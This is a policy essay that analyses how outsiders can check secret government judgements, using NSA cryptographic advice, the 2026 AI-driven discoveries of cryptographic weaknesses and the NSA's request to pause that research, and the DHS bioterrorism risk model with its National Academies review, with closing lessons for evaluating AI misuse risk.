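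Someone other than the builder can take over a back door. In 2015 the network equipment maker Juniper discovered that intruders had altered its firewall software. Outside researchers found that the intruders had replaced the fixed point in Juniper's version of the generator with one of their own, which would have let them read the traffic of Juniper's customers.

### Telling good advice from bad

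The DES tables and the Dual_EC_DRBG points looked much the same to outsiders when the NSA gave its advice, because both were numbers the agency would not explain.

The refusal to discuss them was almost no help in deciding whether to trust the numbers. Suppose someone is 90% confident that an agency is giving honest advice, and thinks that an honest agency would keep its reasons secret 95% of the time and a dishonest one always would. After a refusal, their confidence should fall only to 89.5%:

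(0.9 × 0.95) ÷ (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 1) ≈ 0.895

A better test is to ask for something that costs an honest adviser little. For Dual_EC_DRBG, the NSA could have picked the points by a public procedure that left no room for a secret number. If an honest agency would refuse this 10% of the time and a dishonest one 90% of the time, a refusal should cut the same person's confidence from 90% to 50%. (All these figures are invented.)

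That test would have backfired with DES. Biham and Shamir found that randomly chosen tables were usually weaker than IBM's, so a public procedure that picked them at random would have lost the benefit of the secret advice. A reviewer with a security clearance was probably the best check available, and the Senate committee's verdict on the tables has held up. But no committee publicly examined Dual_EC_DRBG before the leaks, and NIST, which was supposed to be independent, had relied on the NSA's expertise.

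### The discoveries of 2026

In both of those cases the NSA knew something that companies and academics did not, but in 2026 AI developers made a discovery and took it to the agency. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) traces the matter to private talks that began in the summer, in which Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption.

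The public first heard of this on 2 December. The NSA urged the owners of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, as Matishak and Martin reported in *Feds* (2026). These newer methods are designed to withstand quantum computers that may exist one day. In a separate statement with CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director, the NSA disclosed that American companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, but said it saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Eight technology companies endorsed the guidance the same day.

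Britain confirmed the discovery a day later. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) quotes Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, as calling it new and valid. Whitehouse had learned of it from the Americans through classified channels. He would not name the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers, and he referred questions about the secrecy to the NSA.

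In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI gave their own account, saying that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. According to the statement, the weaknesses are in the mathematics itself and have always been there, but they do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards or pose an immediate threat to the public. The companies said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates. They brought forward the migration of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027.

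The timing caused confusion, because on 30 November Anthropic had published unrelated research on a theoretical quantum attack on some post-quantum methods. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week in which bitcoin plunged and even security experts struggled to tell how serious the threat was. On 3 December NIST said it was confident in the post-quantum standards and promised an earlier date for retiring the older ones. But it named no algorithms, and Soghoian (2026) observes in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that NIST seems to have been responding to the published research and not to the secret discoveries.

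Anthropic had been much more open in the summer. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a reduced version of the common cipher AES. Neither finding affected systems in use, so publishing them endangered nobody, but people do depend on the algorithms involved in December.

### Whether to disclose a flaw

When US government experts find a software flaw, several agencies, including the NSA, the CIA and the Commerce Department, decide through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process whether to tell the software's maker or keep the flaw secret. Under a charter that the White House published in 2017, they consider how many people use the product, how much damage an attacker could do, whether the maker can fix the flaw, and how likely an adversary is to find it. They weigh these factors against the flaw's value for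 spying, military operations or police work. GCHQ runs a similar process in Britain. Both governments say they disclose flaws by default, but Soghoian argues that the American process favours secrecy and probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics of cryptography.

The chance that someone else will find the same flaw matters a great deal. The research organisation RAND estimated in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017) that outsiders discover and disclose about 5.7% of a stock of secret software flaws each year. Using different data, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris put the yearly rate of rediscovery at 15% to 20% that same year. At a yearly rate of 5.7%, the chance that someone else finds a given flaw within seven years is 34% (1 − 0.943^7), and at 15% it is 68%.

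AI will probably raise these rates, perhaps by a lot for mathematical flaws, which only rare experts used to be able to find. IBM and the NSA kept differential cryptanalysis to themselves for about sixteen years. In 2026, two companies independently found weaknesses within months of each other. They have not revealed whether they found the same ones, but if they did, a third developer may soon find them too.

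A weakness in a cipher is also harder to repair than a software bug. A software maker can often send out a fix within days, while replacing a cipher across a bank or a government can take years. Nobody can re-encrypt messages that a spy has already recorded. In the release that Tsai (2026) reproduces in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, the NSA warned that adversaries are already storing encrypted information to read later.

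The Canadian mathematician Michele Mosca has a simple rule for this problem. Let x be the number of years that messages must stay secret, y the years that migration takes, and z the years until an adversary can break the old cipher. Some secrets will get out if

x + y > z

The table shows how many years' worth of messages an adversary who records everything will be able to read too soon, assuming each message must stay secret for ten years.

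| Years until the adversary can break the cipher | Migration takes seven years | Migration takes one year |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 2 | 0 |
| 8 | 9 | 3 |

In the bottom row, it is too late to protect messages from the past two years, but migrating faster protects six years of later messages.

The NSA and the companies have told the public that the secret discoveries mean z is smaller than people thought, but not how much smaller. That justifies starting the migration sooner, but a hospital would need more detail to decide whether to delay other urgent work, or which of its systems to move first. If the weakness affects only one family of algorithms, an organisation with few engineers could start there and move the rest at a safer pace. Soghoian fears that a rushed migration will take important systems down.

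Withholding the algorithm's name may not have kept it secret, because useful guidance has to specify what to replace. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, studied the methods that the NSA flagged and inferred that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably much weaker than people thought. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, had been briefed, and Tsai also quotes him advising people to assume that anything using elliptic curves or RSA, another common encryption method, is affected. The Financial Times reported that nobody had broken RSA-2048, the usual form of RSA.

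Valsorda's inference is reasonable but uncertain. In its guidance, the NSA told operators to remove methods not approved for sensitive government networks, and it had already dropped 256-bit curves from its approved list in 2015. Outsiders wondered then, too, whether the agency knew of a weakness. In *A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma*, Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes reviewed the theories but could not settle the question from public evidence.

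Soghoian raises the possibility that the NSA already knew about the 2026 weaknesses and had kept them secret for its own use. If so, the world could have had years longer to migrate. There is no public evidence that the NSA knew earlier. Whitehouse called the discovery new, but he had heard about it from the NSA.

### The request to stop looking

On 3 December The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research. According to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), any further work was to go to a small team that coordinated with the agency. A later Reuters story, carried by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), also named Google and dated Anthropic's pause to October. VandeHei was less sure that every company had complied.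 The companies' joint statement did not mention a pause.

According to Reuters' two unnamed sources, the NSA is considering going further, possibly by requiring security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry, demanding a first look at significant findings, and limiting what customers can do with commercial models. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal rules or who would enforce them. The legal basis isn't obvious, since a company's private discovery normally falls outside the classification system unless it concerns nuclear weapons.

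In 1981 a group of academics and officials recommended that cryptographers voluntarily send their papers to the NSA before publication. Some did for a time, but open research in the field kept growing. In the 1990s the government tried to control the export of strong encryption but largely gave up. A federal appeals panel found in 1999 that some of those controls unconstitutionally restrained speech, although the court later withdrew the opinion for a rehearing that never took place.

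*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) makes the main argument against slowing the research. Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT professor who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, accepts that researchers should be careful about disclosing weaknesses in systems people use, and welcomes closer coordination with security agencies. But she argues that people trust a cipher because many experts have tried and failed to break it, so slowing research would give them less reason to trust it. She adds that no one can assume a mathematical discovery will stay within one country or a few laboratories. The article discloses that Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, though her argument doesn't depend on that.

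The history of DES supports only part of this. It shows that open research eventually finds what an agency hides, but also that an agency can keep a mathematical secret for well over a decade. Goldwasser's argument is stronger now because the research no longer needs a large team of rare specialists. Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would do the work Americans could not. One of Reuters' sources estimated that Anthropic lost nearly two months, and noted that, by some estimates, Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones.

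There is a reasonable case for restricting this work. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China could steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption. A finished attack stored on a company's server is worth stealing, and the developers are responsible for their own security. Sam Altman of OpenAI supported the government's right to decide who sees such work, calling encryption a special case. A short pause while the companies moved their results somewhere safer would be easy to defend, but an open-ended one is much harder to defend because the search for weaknesses also shows defenders which systems to replace. A compromise would let researchers estimate how weak an algorithm is but restrict work on turning the weakness into a usable attack, although the line between the two may be hard to draw.

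Reuters' sources also raised more practical concerns. Foreign cryptographers at American companies could lose access to their own discoveries if the government classified them. The companies would then have fewer people able to find mistakes in the work.

### Checking a claim that both sides withhold

Here the developers and the agency both have the evidence, and everyone else has to trust them. This differs from the tests of Claude for nuclear risks, where the agency kept the evidence and the developer had to trust the agency. The NCSC has provided the closest thing to a second opinion. Whitehouse's word "valid" suggests that its experts examined the discovery, but the NCSC has not said whether they tested it or relied on the NSA's assessment. As Soghoian understands it, other people who know the details are sworn to secrecy, and they would risk losing access if they spoke.

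The behaviour of the NSA, Anthropic and OpenAI is some evidence that the threat is real. If the NSA's warning succeeds, foreign governments will also adopt stronger encryption, which will make the agency's own eavesdropping harder. Anthropic and OpenAI are committing themselves to an expensive migration on a short deadline. It would be odd to do either over a trivial result. But a warning also makes the companies' models look powerful and gives the NSA a reason to supervise research, so their actions are weak evidence of how large the weakness is.

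The new post-quantum methods are easier to check than the threat they address. NIST chose the main ones through a public competition, and academics from many countries designed them and have spent years trying to break them. After Dual_EC_DRBG, people have reason to be wary when the NSA tells them to switch to a new standard, but a bank can adopt these methods without trusting the NSA's account of what is wrong with the old ones.

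How outsiders could check the discovery itself depends on the kind of attack. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, explains in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that a complete attack like the one on HAWK is very easy to verify, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers a key. A subtler improvement is harder to verify, because even if a computer checks a proof of it, human experts still have to make sure it proves the right statement.

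The companies could demonstrate a complete attack without revealing the method. Outside cryptographers would create keys for a deliberately weakened version of the cipher, still too strong for any known technique, and ask the companies to recover them. Success would prove that the companies had something new, and the largest key they could recover would roughly indicate its strength. The test would reveal which algorithm is affected, so it would have to wait until the most important systems had migrated, or be done before a few academics with security clearances. It also might not be possible yet, because according to VandeHei, the companies have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. If the attack is only an estimate, the companies could show only the reasoning behind it.

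## A classified bioterrorism model that outsiders were allowed to examine

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) built a classified threat model of bioterrorism and asked the National Academies to review it. A committee of scientists from outside the department studied the classified work and published its criticisms in the National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008). DHS published a long rebuttal, so readers without a clearance could follow the dispute. Outsiders had learned much less thirty years earlier, when the Senate intelligence committee investigated the NSA's work on DES and published a short summary that critics could not check.

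### From the choice of agent to the number of deaths

President George W. Bush ordered the assessments in April 2004, and DHS completed the first on 31 January 2006, according to the National Academies' *Interim Report on Methodological Improvements to the Department of Homeland Security's Biological* (2007). Battelle Memorial Institute, a research contractor in Ohio, did the work. *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008) describes the 28 agents in the model as 27 natural pathogens and an engineered form of anthrax resistant to several drugs. All five authors had served on the review committee, which Gregory Parnell had chaired.

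The model was an event tree, a method engineers developed to study accidents at nuclear reactors. Each fork is an event, and each branch is a possible outcome with a probability. *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*, a chapter by the National Academies committee, describes 17 stages. The first three are how often terrorists try to attack (four possible outcomes), the type of target (eight) and the agent (28). The tree then follows the attackers as they obtain, produce, move and release the agent. At five stages the authorities may stop the attackers or detect the attack, and at the other twelve the attackers choose the outcome. Multiplying the number of outcomes at each stage gives just over a billion possible paths.

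Many paths end early because the attackers fail to make the agent or somebody catches them. DHS ran the tree separately for each agent, which left between 1,184 and 192,928 scenarios per agent.

Experts supplied the probabilities, usually as an average with a range around it. The computer drew 500 sets of probabilities from these ranges and solved the tree for each set. Other models estimated how much of the agent the attackers would release, how far it would spread and how many people doctors could save. For each scenario, the calculation was

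risk = probability of the scenario × expected deaths

Given that attackers had chosen a particular agent, a typical scenario had a probability of about one in ten billion and might kill tens of thousands of people. At 20,000 deaths, it would add 0.000002 to the agent's expected death toll. The program added up these amounts for each agent, and DHS ranked the 28 agents by the result.

### What the committee saw, and how it published

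DHS had classified the assessment as Secret. Committee members received a classified briefing on the results in August 2006, and two of them had time to read the full report at Battelle in early October. On 16 October copies went to Parnell, fellow member Gerald Brown and the Academies' headquarters. Parnell taught at West Point and Brown at the Naval Postgraduate School, so both were independent of DHS but familiar with defence work.

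The rebuttal, DHS (2008), gives these dates because they became part of the dispute. The committee's interim report in early 2007 had called the method "adequate but incomplete". Its final report was far harsher, and explained that the committee had received the full assessment only after the interim report came out. DHS answered that the chair had already had a copy for at least three months by then. Perhaps two members had the document while the rest were still relying on briefings. If the committee's explanation is right, reviewers who see only an agency's slides may judge its work much too favorably.

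The assessment lacked a complete mathematical description, and DHS had to write one at the committee's request. Nobody briefed the members on the department's separate studies of single-agent attacks or gave them details of how the program had simulated casualties.

To avoid revealing secrets, the committee used parts of the assessment that DHS had declassified and made up the rest. Its chart of the agent rankings, the assessment's main result, uses fictitious data, and its running example is a hypothetical anthrax attack on commuters. It left out the full list of outcomes at each stage and warned readers that a number in one worked example did not come from DHS. This let the committee publish the equations and explain their flaws without disclosing which agent ranked highest.

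DHS began checking the draft for classified information in January 2008. Under its procedure, the people who created the classified material make the first check, so the model's builders were among the first to read the criticism. They also wrote 22 pages of technical objections during the check. The report came out on 26 September 2008, about eight months after DHS received the draft and two years after the committee first met. DHS posted it on the same web page as the department's objections, *Comments Relative to the National Research Council Report on the 2006 Bioterrorism* (2008).

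### An attacker who changes plans

The committee mainly objected that the model treated a terrorist's decision like the failure of a reactor valve, which doesn't respond to what engineers have done elsewhere in the plant. Terrorists can notice that a country has stockpiled a vaccine and choose a different disease, but in the model their probability of choosing each agent stayed the same. It also stayed the same if scientists found that an agent was much deadlier than they had thought.

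An invented example with two agents shows how much this can matter. Agent A would kill 1,000 people and agent B 600. Experts think attackers would choose A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2, so expected deaths are

0.8 × 1,000 + 0.2 × 600 = 920

A new drug then cuts the deaths from A to 100. With the same probabilities, the model now predicts 200 deaths (0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 600), a fall of 78%. But an attacker who always picks the deadliest option would switch from A to B, so deaths would fall from 1,000 to 600, or by 40%.

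The error can also lead a government to buy the wrong thing. Suppose the same money could instead pay for better hospital care that halves the deaths from both agents.

| What the government buys | Deaths predicted with fixed probabilities | Deaths if attackers pick the deadliest option |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 920 | 1,000 |
| The drug against A | 200 | 600 |
| Better care for both | 460 | 500 |

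The drug looks much better in the fixed model, but the general measure is better against an adaptive attacker. The National Academies made the related point that any ranking of agents would miss a cheap measure that might work against several diseases if none of them were near the top of the list.

Parnell and colleagues also used the attacks of 11 September 2001 as an illustration. Experts asked beforehand would have given low probabilities to the World Trade Center as a target and to airliners as the weapon, and multiplying the two would have made the risk look insignificant. This example is less convincing than the argument about adaptation, because any single detailed scenario is improbable, which is why an event tree adds up thousands of them. An attack can also be unlikely in advance and still happen.

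The committee wanted the model to calculate the attackers' choices rather than take them as inputs. It suggested three approaches. The first calculates which agent and target best serve the attackers' aims and assigns probabilities only to matters such as whether production succeeds. The second has three steps: the government invests in defences, attackers see them and respond, and the government uses those defences to limit the damage. The third uses game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what an opponent does, and lets the number of casualties vary at random.

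### The department's defence of expert judgment

DHS replied that these models assume an attacker who knows too much. It argued that even the US government, after a decade of work on sophisticated simulations, could not always predict how many people a biological attack would kill, and that terrorists would have nothing as good. They would act on their beliefs about how deadly each agent was, and nobody had data on those beliefs. In DHS's view, planning against a perfectly informed attacker would amount to planning for the worst case.

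The department also denied that it had ignored the attackers' intelligence. Analysts from the intelligence agencies had discussed terrorists' aims and methods before giving their probabilities, so the numbers reflected what real groups seemed to want. At a meeting in February 2007, committee member Stephen Pollock had accepted that this was possible. DHS also commissioned two risk specialists to poll other leading experts, and reported that those experts considered event trees at least a reasonable approach or a matter of legitimate debate.

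DHS is right that terrorists may misjudge which agent is worst. In the example, let s be the share of attackers planning to use A who hear about the drug and switch to B. Expected deaths after the drug are then

200 + 400s

If nobody switches, 200 people die, as the fixed model predicts. If half switch, 400 die, which is 57% fewer than the original 920, and if all switch, 600 die, which is 35% fewer. The 35% differs from the earlier 40% because here a fifth of the attackers had chosen B from the start. An agency might have intelligence, unavailable to a professor, about how closely terrorists follow American defences, which would help it estimate s.

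But the reply doesn't make the model a sound guide to spending. An analyst who gave a probability of 0.8 in 2006 may have thought hard about how terrorists reason, yet the number only estimates what they would choose given the defences of 2006. To estimate how a new drug would change the risk, somebody has to ask the analyst again. DHS used the model for this kind of question, because the assessment compared ways of reducing risk and set priorities for medical research.

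### Wrong formulas and missing units

Terrorists who succeed once may attack again. If each further attack succeeds with probability p, and the attackers continue until somebody stops them, the expected number of successes after a first one is

1 ÷ (1 − p)

including the first. With p at 0.9 that makes 10. The assessment contained a different formula, which gives 1.25, and after the committee pointed this out on a visit to Battelle, the contractor sent a corrected one that gives 91. The committee had chosen 0.9 to make the difference plain.

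DHS admitted this mistake, called it typographical, and said it had no effect on the published ranking. The explanation was that DHS had divided each agent's risk by the total for all agents, a step the committee also disliked. This turned the results into shares that added up to 1, and an error that multiplies every agent's risk by the same amount cancels out in the division. Outsiders can't easily tell whether this error cancelled out exactly, because in the committee's description the chance of repeated attacks depends on the first stage of the tree, which also affects the choice of target and, through it, the agent.

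Dividing each agent's expected deaths by the total also hides real improvements. In the invented example, before the drug, A accounts for 800 of the 920 expected deaths, or 87%, and B for 13%. If better alarms and quarantine cut deaths from both agents by two-thirds, the shares are still 87% and 13%. The National Academies called such results useless for managing risk, and guessed that DHS had wanted to soften some stark figures. The division didn't protect any secret, since the results were classified either way.

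DHS answered that its readers had asked for relative risks. A White House official who used the assessment had told the committee that he was satisfied with it. Relative risks are good enough for deciding which agent a laboratory should study first, but they can't show whether a billion dollars of vaccine is worth buying. Oddly, DHS didn't restore the absolute risks, although it said it could do so easily.

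The committee and DHS also disagreed about how to handle uncertainty. The committee proved that when experts give a range for a probability, only the average affects the overall expected result. If a branch has a probability of either 0.1 or 0.3, and both are equally likely, the expected result is the same as if the probability were 0.2. The committee therefore recommended asking experts for single numbers. DHS wanted to keep the ranges because they showed officials how uncertain the ranking was. The mathematics is correct, but DHS had the stronger argument, because a reader who sees only the averages may take a ranking from 1 to 28 as settled.

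The experts disagreed widely. One of the few inputs the committee saw was the chance that a particular agent would be chosen. One expert put it above 40%, another at almost 30%, a third above 10% and a handful at about 5%, with the rest much lower. Because risk is calculated as a product, raising this probability from 5% to 40% makes the agent look eight times as dangerous. Readers of the assessment's executive summary could not have learned of this disagreement from it.

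### Which model did they review?

DHS's most damaging charge concerned the spread of disease. The committee's draft criticised a model that follows people from susceptible to exposed, infected and recovered, saying it needed far more data than anyone had. DHS replied that in 2006 it had used this kind of model only for the six contagious agents. The committee had apparently based its criticism on a presentation about plans for the 2008 version.

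Worse, the draft closely followed the wording of an e-mail from Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard professor, without crediting him. DHS printed both passages, which are nearly identical. Lipsitch was not on the committee, had missed part of that one presentation, and said he had been exposed to the work for an hour. His general warning about complicated models and thin data may still be right, and Parnell and colleagues repeated the criticism after the final report came out. But this part of the draft was a poor review of what DHS had done in 2006.

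Peer review was unlikely to catch the problem because the experts who reviewed the draft for the Academies could not read the classified assessment and had only the committee's description of it. The committee and DHS also disagree about how the program drew its probabilities. Outsiders can quickly check the formula for repeated attacks, but they cannot tell who is right about the sampling because DHS's evidence is in appendices to the Secret report.

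### The recommendation, and three later versions

The draft recommended that the assessment "should not be used as a basis for decision making" until DHS had corrected its faults. Parnell and colleagues report that the committee unanimously found it unsuitable for managing risk. They wrote that it should not be the foundation for later assessments, or for a combined one covering chemical and nuclear terrorism. They wanted DHS to set up an independent panel of senior specialists to guide the corrections and report on progress.

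DHS thought this verdict went much too far. It pointed out that a simpler analysis it had run alongside the event tree had confirmed 75% to 80% of the priorities, and that the committee had barely mentioned it. The agreement is some reassurance about the ranking, but two methods can agree because they share the same experts and assumptions.

The department issued further assessments in 2008, 2010 and 2017. The 2008 version added indirect economic damage and effects on agriculture but still reported relative risks. Okutani (2007) had noted in *The U.S. Threat Assessment Process and Oversight for Biological Research at NBACC* that it would use the same probabilistic method. Parnell and colleagues found nothing in the 2008 version that would have changed their conclusions.

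Meanwhile, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) was examining whether anyone used these assessments. GAO's *Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Risk Assessments* (2012) found that DHS had spent at least $70 million on more than 20 of them since 2004. They had directly informed two of the department's twelve plans for responding to an attack and indirectly informed seven. If planners mostly ignore a secret model, its errors can go uncorrected for years without doing much harm, but the money spent on it brings little benefit.

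The 2017 version added models of attackers' decisions. GAO's *Biothreat Awareness* reports that DHS managers had told their staff to deal with the earlier criticism before producing another full assessment. DHS said it had acted on 12 of the committee's 13 recommendations and declined the one about dropping ranges of probability. GAO did not check whether the changes solved the problems. The new model was also bigger, with 37 agents and more than five billion scenarios, though the committee had asked for a simpler one.

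Some of the changes made the experts' contribution easier to judge. Fifteen specialists, including people from the intelligence agencies, answered a survey, and DHS now recorded whether each answer rested on official reporting or personal opinion. DHS also posted its methods on a secure website for officials with access, and used the assessments to find important but uncertain inputs, which its biodefence laboratory then measured. By 2017 that research had updated 62 data points about eight biological hazards. Such research can improve estimates of an agent's effects, but it cannot measure what a terrorist will choose.

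### Criticism that needed no secrets

Most of the committee's objections were about method. Someone without a clearance could have raised these methodological objections if DHS had published its equations.

| Criticism | What it concerned | Did a critic need to see secrets? |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers have fixed probabilities | Method | No |
| Wrong formula for repeated attacks | Method | No, only the formula |
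| Risks appear only as shares of a total | Method | No |
| Models too detailed for the data | Method and facts | To judge the actual inputs, yes |
| Experts disagreed widely about agents | Secret facts | Yes |

DHS could probably have published the method from the start, since the slides explaining it to the committee have file names that mark them as unclassified. Access to classified information helped the committee mainly to learn what DHS had actually done, and the committee still seems to have got one part of that wrong. It did not audit the classified facts. According to DHS, the committee's draft placed the sources and reliability of the data outside its scope, so the review could not establish whether the experts' probabilities were any good.

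The point about adaptation applies fairly directly to AI testing. An analyst who uses Murray and colleagues' formula for misuse risk makes the same mistake as DHS if they account for a new safeguard by changing only the chance of success. Suppose a filter stops 90% of the people who try to misuse a model, but half of those it stops get the same help from a model that anyone can download. The filter then prevents 45% of the harm. A threat model built around a single hardest step has a similar weakness, because a group that gets stuck there may switch to a different weapon.

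The criticism is weaker against the tests themselves. A benchmark that measures whether a model can break into a network doesn't depend on predicting who will use the model, so its score can be right even if every estimate of terrorists' intentions is wrong. The criticism is stronger when officials use the score to judge danger. Under Executive Order 14409 the NSA does this with a threshold, and reviewers would need to see how it chose the threshold as well as the tasks.

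Two years is also far too long for a review of any particular AI model, which may be obsolete before the reviewers have their clearances. But the DHS method lasted through several assessments, and AI testing methods may likewise outlast several generations of models, so a standing panel could examine the methods once and return when they changed. The research centres that the Federation of American Scientists proposes as assessors could do that job. At least one or two cleared specialists who had no part in writing the panel's reports should review them, because such reviewers might have noticed in 2008 that the committee was criticising the wrong model.
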